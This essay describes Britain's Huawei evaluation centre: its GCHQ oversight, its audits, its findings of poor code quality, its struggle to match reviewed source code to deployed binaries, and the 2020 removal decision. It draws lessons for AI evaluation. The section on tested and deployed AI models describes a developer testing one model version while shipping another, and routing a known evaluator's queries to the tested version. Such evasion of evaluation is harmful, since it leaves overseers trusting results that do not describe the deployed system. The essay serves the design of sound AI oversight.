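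The committee was still unhappy. It had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre, and it thought a "self-policing arrangement" was unlikely to provide enough assurance or to look as if it did. It wanted GCHQ to employ the staff.

The government kept the engineers as Huawei employees, mainly to protect their access. As employees, they could use Huawei's internal records of known defects and talk to its designers. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have been an obstacle for outsiders, according to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser. The adviser acknowledged that employment by Huawei appeared to create conflicts of interest, but recommended closer supervision rather than a change of employer.

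### How Britain supervised the centre

After the review, GCHQ took the lead in appointing the centre's senior managers. All permanent staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. Vetting usually took six months, during which new recruits worked under escort. Three recruits failed in 2017 and one in 2018, and the centre removed them. Many other applicants did not reach that stage, which made it harder to hire in a field already short of skilled people.

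GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later took over technical supervision. It approved the yearly work plan, which it drew up with the centre and the telecoms operators. Huawei, the NCSC and the affected operators normally received the results at the same time, so Huawei couldn't withhold bad ones.

An Oversight Board began supervising the arrangement in early 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from Huawei, the centre, government departments and the operators. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed. Huawei could therefore argue against a critical report but couldn't block it. The board, including its Huawei executives, agreed unanimously to several harsh reports.

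Each year the accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence, at the British government's expense. Its auditors, who also had Developed Vetting, checked whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre's budget, hiring, plans or reports. They reported no major problems in the audits from 2017 to 2020, but they didn't assess the quality of the technical work, the security of the centre's computers or the wisdom of the whole arrangement. Huawei also had a say in choosing the auditor, because the Board's chair and deputy chair both had to approve the choice.

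The audits did find lapses. In 2019, three reports on minor flaws reached Huawei before they reached the NCSC or the operators. The letter giving the centre's director authority over money and staff expired in December 2020, and Huawei was late in replacing it. That year, a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine, and the Board objected.

### What the engineers found

The Board's published verdict worsened sharply between 2017 and 2018. The table draws on the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) and its annual reports for 2018 to 2021. Each report mostly covers the previous calendar year.

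| Report | Product evaluations | Product builds matched to reviewed code | Main judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2018 | 27 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance |
| 2021 | 24 | 8 | No overall improvement in quality |

The Board gave two main reasons for its 2018 judgement. The centre couldn't trace the code it examined to the software in use, and some Huawei products relied on another company's software that would lose normal support in 2020, years before the products were due to be retired.

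In 2019 the Board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. The centre had found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in a year. A mobile base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used security library, in four different versions. A later release cut this to six copies, but still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006. In places, programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one, which would make the code look safer than it was to anyone reading it.

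Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering. The Board replied that this was only a proposed budget for activities Huawei hadn't yet specified. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and Huawei's repair introduced another major problem. By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed many individual faults, but the general quality of its software hadn't improved.

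The Board used "limited assurance" to mean that it doubted Britain could keep managing the risks in the long term, not that British networks had become more dangerous. It noted that operators could protect themselves better once they knew about the flaws. The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects found so far. However, GCHQ had told Parliament's committee that nobody could check more than a million lines of code and be sure of finding everything, so the centre could not rule out a hidden backdoor.

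It is also hard to know how much worse Huawei was than its competitors. The NCSC had no other arrangement like this one, and engineers will find more faults in code they have read for years than in code they never see. The Board did, however, find Huawei well below normal good practice in the industry.

### Matching the code to the equipment

A review of source code is useful only if the equipment runs that code. To check this, the centre had to connect two versions of the same software:

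1. Huawei's programmers write source code, which people can read.
2. A compiler and other tools turn it into a binary, which a machine can run.
3. Huawei gives the source code to the centre and the binary to the operators.
4. The centre builds its own binary from the source code it has received and compares it with the operators' binary.
5. If it can explain every difference, it knows it has the right code.

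The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the code. In December 2016 Huawei promised to deliver all of it, and within a year it had sent complete replacements. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. An engineer who had reviewed the earlier packages perfectly could have missed a flaw in the code Huawei left out.

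Having the complete code didn't solve the problem, because Huawei couldn't reliably reproduce its own binaries. The computers it used to build them contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools could produce different results from the same code. In 2018 the centre succeeded with a single broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with other parts of their networks. By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, but each match took a special project. Operators also used different versions of the same equipment, and four operators had five versions of one 5G base station between them.

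A match proves only that the centre has the right code. The code can still be terrible.

### Tested and deployed AI models

AI evaluators face a similar problem, because a developer can give them one version of a model to test and release another. This can happen without deceit, for example if the developer trains the model further after the test, compresses it to save money, or changes its filters and instructions.

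Checking the model itself should be easier than checking Huawei's software, because nobody would have to rebuild anything. A developer could calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights it gives an evaluator, and a trusted inspector could check that the weights on the developer's servers have the same fingerprint. But most outside evaluators never hold the weights, and the product also includes filters, instructions and tools. AISI, for example, tested Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, so it wasn't testing the product that ordinary customers used. A fingerprint would need to cover those other parts as well as the weights.

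An evaluator without that access could repeat its tests on the public service after release. This would catch large changes, but not small ones. Suppose a model passes 80% of 100 tasks. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 5.7 percentage points.

The second score could easily be 11 points higher or lower by chance. The evaluator would also have to use ordinary accounts, because a developer that recognised the evaluator could send its questions to the version already tested.

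### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

In January 2020 the British government decided to restrict Huawei's role in 5G networks without banning it. Technology's Legal Edge (2020), a law blog, lists the NCSC's reasons for calling Huawei a high-risk vendor: its large market share combined with its duty to obey Chinese law, China's history of cyberattacks, Huawei's poor engineering, and American trade restrictions. Of these, the centre could test only the engineering. Nobody can learn from code what the Chinese government might order Huawei to do in ten years.

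In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions to stop Huawei from getting chips designed or made with American technology. The NCSC (2020) concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips or try to replace American technology altogether. It thought gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Huawei's record, as documented by the centre, gave the NCSC little confidence that the company could manage such a redesign safely.

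The sanctions also affected the centre directly. It was legally part of Huawei's British company, which was on the American sanctions list, so Huawei couldn't send it the affected equipment or designs. In November 2020 the centre moved to a new company that Huawei still ultimately owned but that wasn't on the list. American sanctions had nearly stopped evaluations that both Britain and Huawei wanted to continue. A British evaluator of a Chinese AI model could face the same problem if it relied on American chips or software.

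On 14 July 2020, Britain announced that Huawei could not supply new 5G equipment from 31 December and that operators must remove its existing 5G equipment by the end of 2027 (Baker McKenzie, 2020). The Oversight Board had no input into the decision. The official reason was sanctions, but the Council on Foreign Relations also points to the COVID-19 crisis and China's crackdown in Hong Kong. If those also influenced the decision, better code might not have kept Huawei in the network.

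### Did Huawei's money soften the findings?

Huawei's funding of the centre didn't prevent severe criticism of the company. The centre's staff grew from 22 in 2013 to 38 in 2018, the year of its harshest findings, and Huawei kept paying. Huawei could have closed the centre, but would probably have lost British customers. The engineers also had less reason than most employees to fear annoying their employer, because GCHQ led the appointment of their managers and Huawei's headquarters didn't set their pay. NCSC officials, who weren't on Huawei's payroll, wrote the technical assessments in the Board's reports.

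The centre is therefore good evidence that a vendor can pay for honest evaluation when someone else controls the hiring, the work and the report. It offers little evidence that payment is harmless without those controls, which many private AI evaluations lack.

Huawei's control over information did more damage than its control over money. It withheld part of the code for years and rejected the centre's 2016 findings of defects in its build process, which later work confirmed. The British side was also slow to draw conclusions. According to the 2018 report, the 2017 report had already described the missing code and the failed matching. Yet the 2017 report's official summary still called the risks sufficiently mitigated. Officials who had designed the centre and kept calling it the best way to manage Huawei had their own reason to hope it was working.

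### Who trusted the people with clearance

The engineers' British security clearance was meant to reassure Britain. Huawei was probably reassured more by employing the engineers and keeping the code in its own building, which its security staff had inspected and approved. Huawei was still taking a considerable risk, because people vetted by a foreign intelligence agency could read the code for equipment that 140 countries used.

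They could also learn of a flaw before Huawei did. In rare cases of national importance, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while British operators protected themselves, as it did in 2019. That was sensible for Britain, but China had reason to worry that GCHQ might exploit such a flaw elsewhere, though there is no evidence that it did.

The Board's reports don't record what the Chinese government thought. Huawei kept cooperating for a decade and let British officials run searches on its live development systems in Shanghai, so the government seems to have at least tolerated the arrangement, though not necessarily trusted it. The equivalent for an American AI developer would be to pay for a laboratory in Beijing, staff it with engineers cleared by Chinese intelligence and give them its model's weights. The US government would almost certainly forbid that, but embedded AI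 evaluators are a much smaller concession.

### What other countries did with the results

Other governments were interested in copying the centre, according to the 2013 review, but they made little direct use of its technical results. Both sides of the argument over Huawei found support in Britain's experience. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) judged that the 2019 findings strengthened American officials' case against the company, even though the Board had found no sign of Chinese interference. The Council on Foreign Relations says Britain's confidence that it could manage the risk gave political cover to undecided European governments. RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei* notes that the European Union assessed 5G risks itself.

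A technical obstacle also made it hard for countries to share results. Huawei said that Britain's 5G base stations came from a global product line, but gave the NCSC no evidence of this, so the centre couldn't rely on tests done abroad. Another country would have had the same difficulty with British tests. Even an evaluator that everyone trusted would have needed to show that its results applied to the equipment each country had bought.
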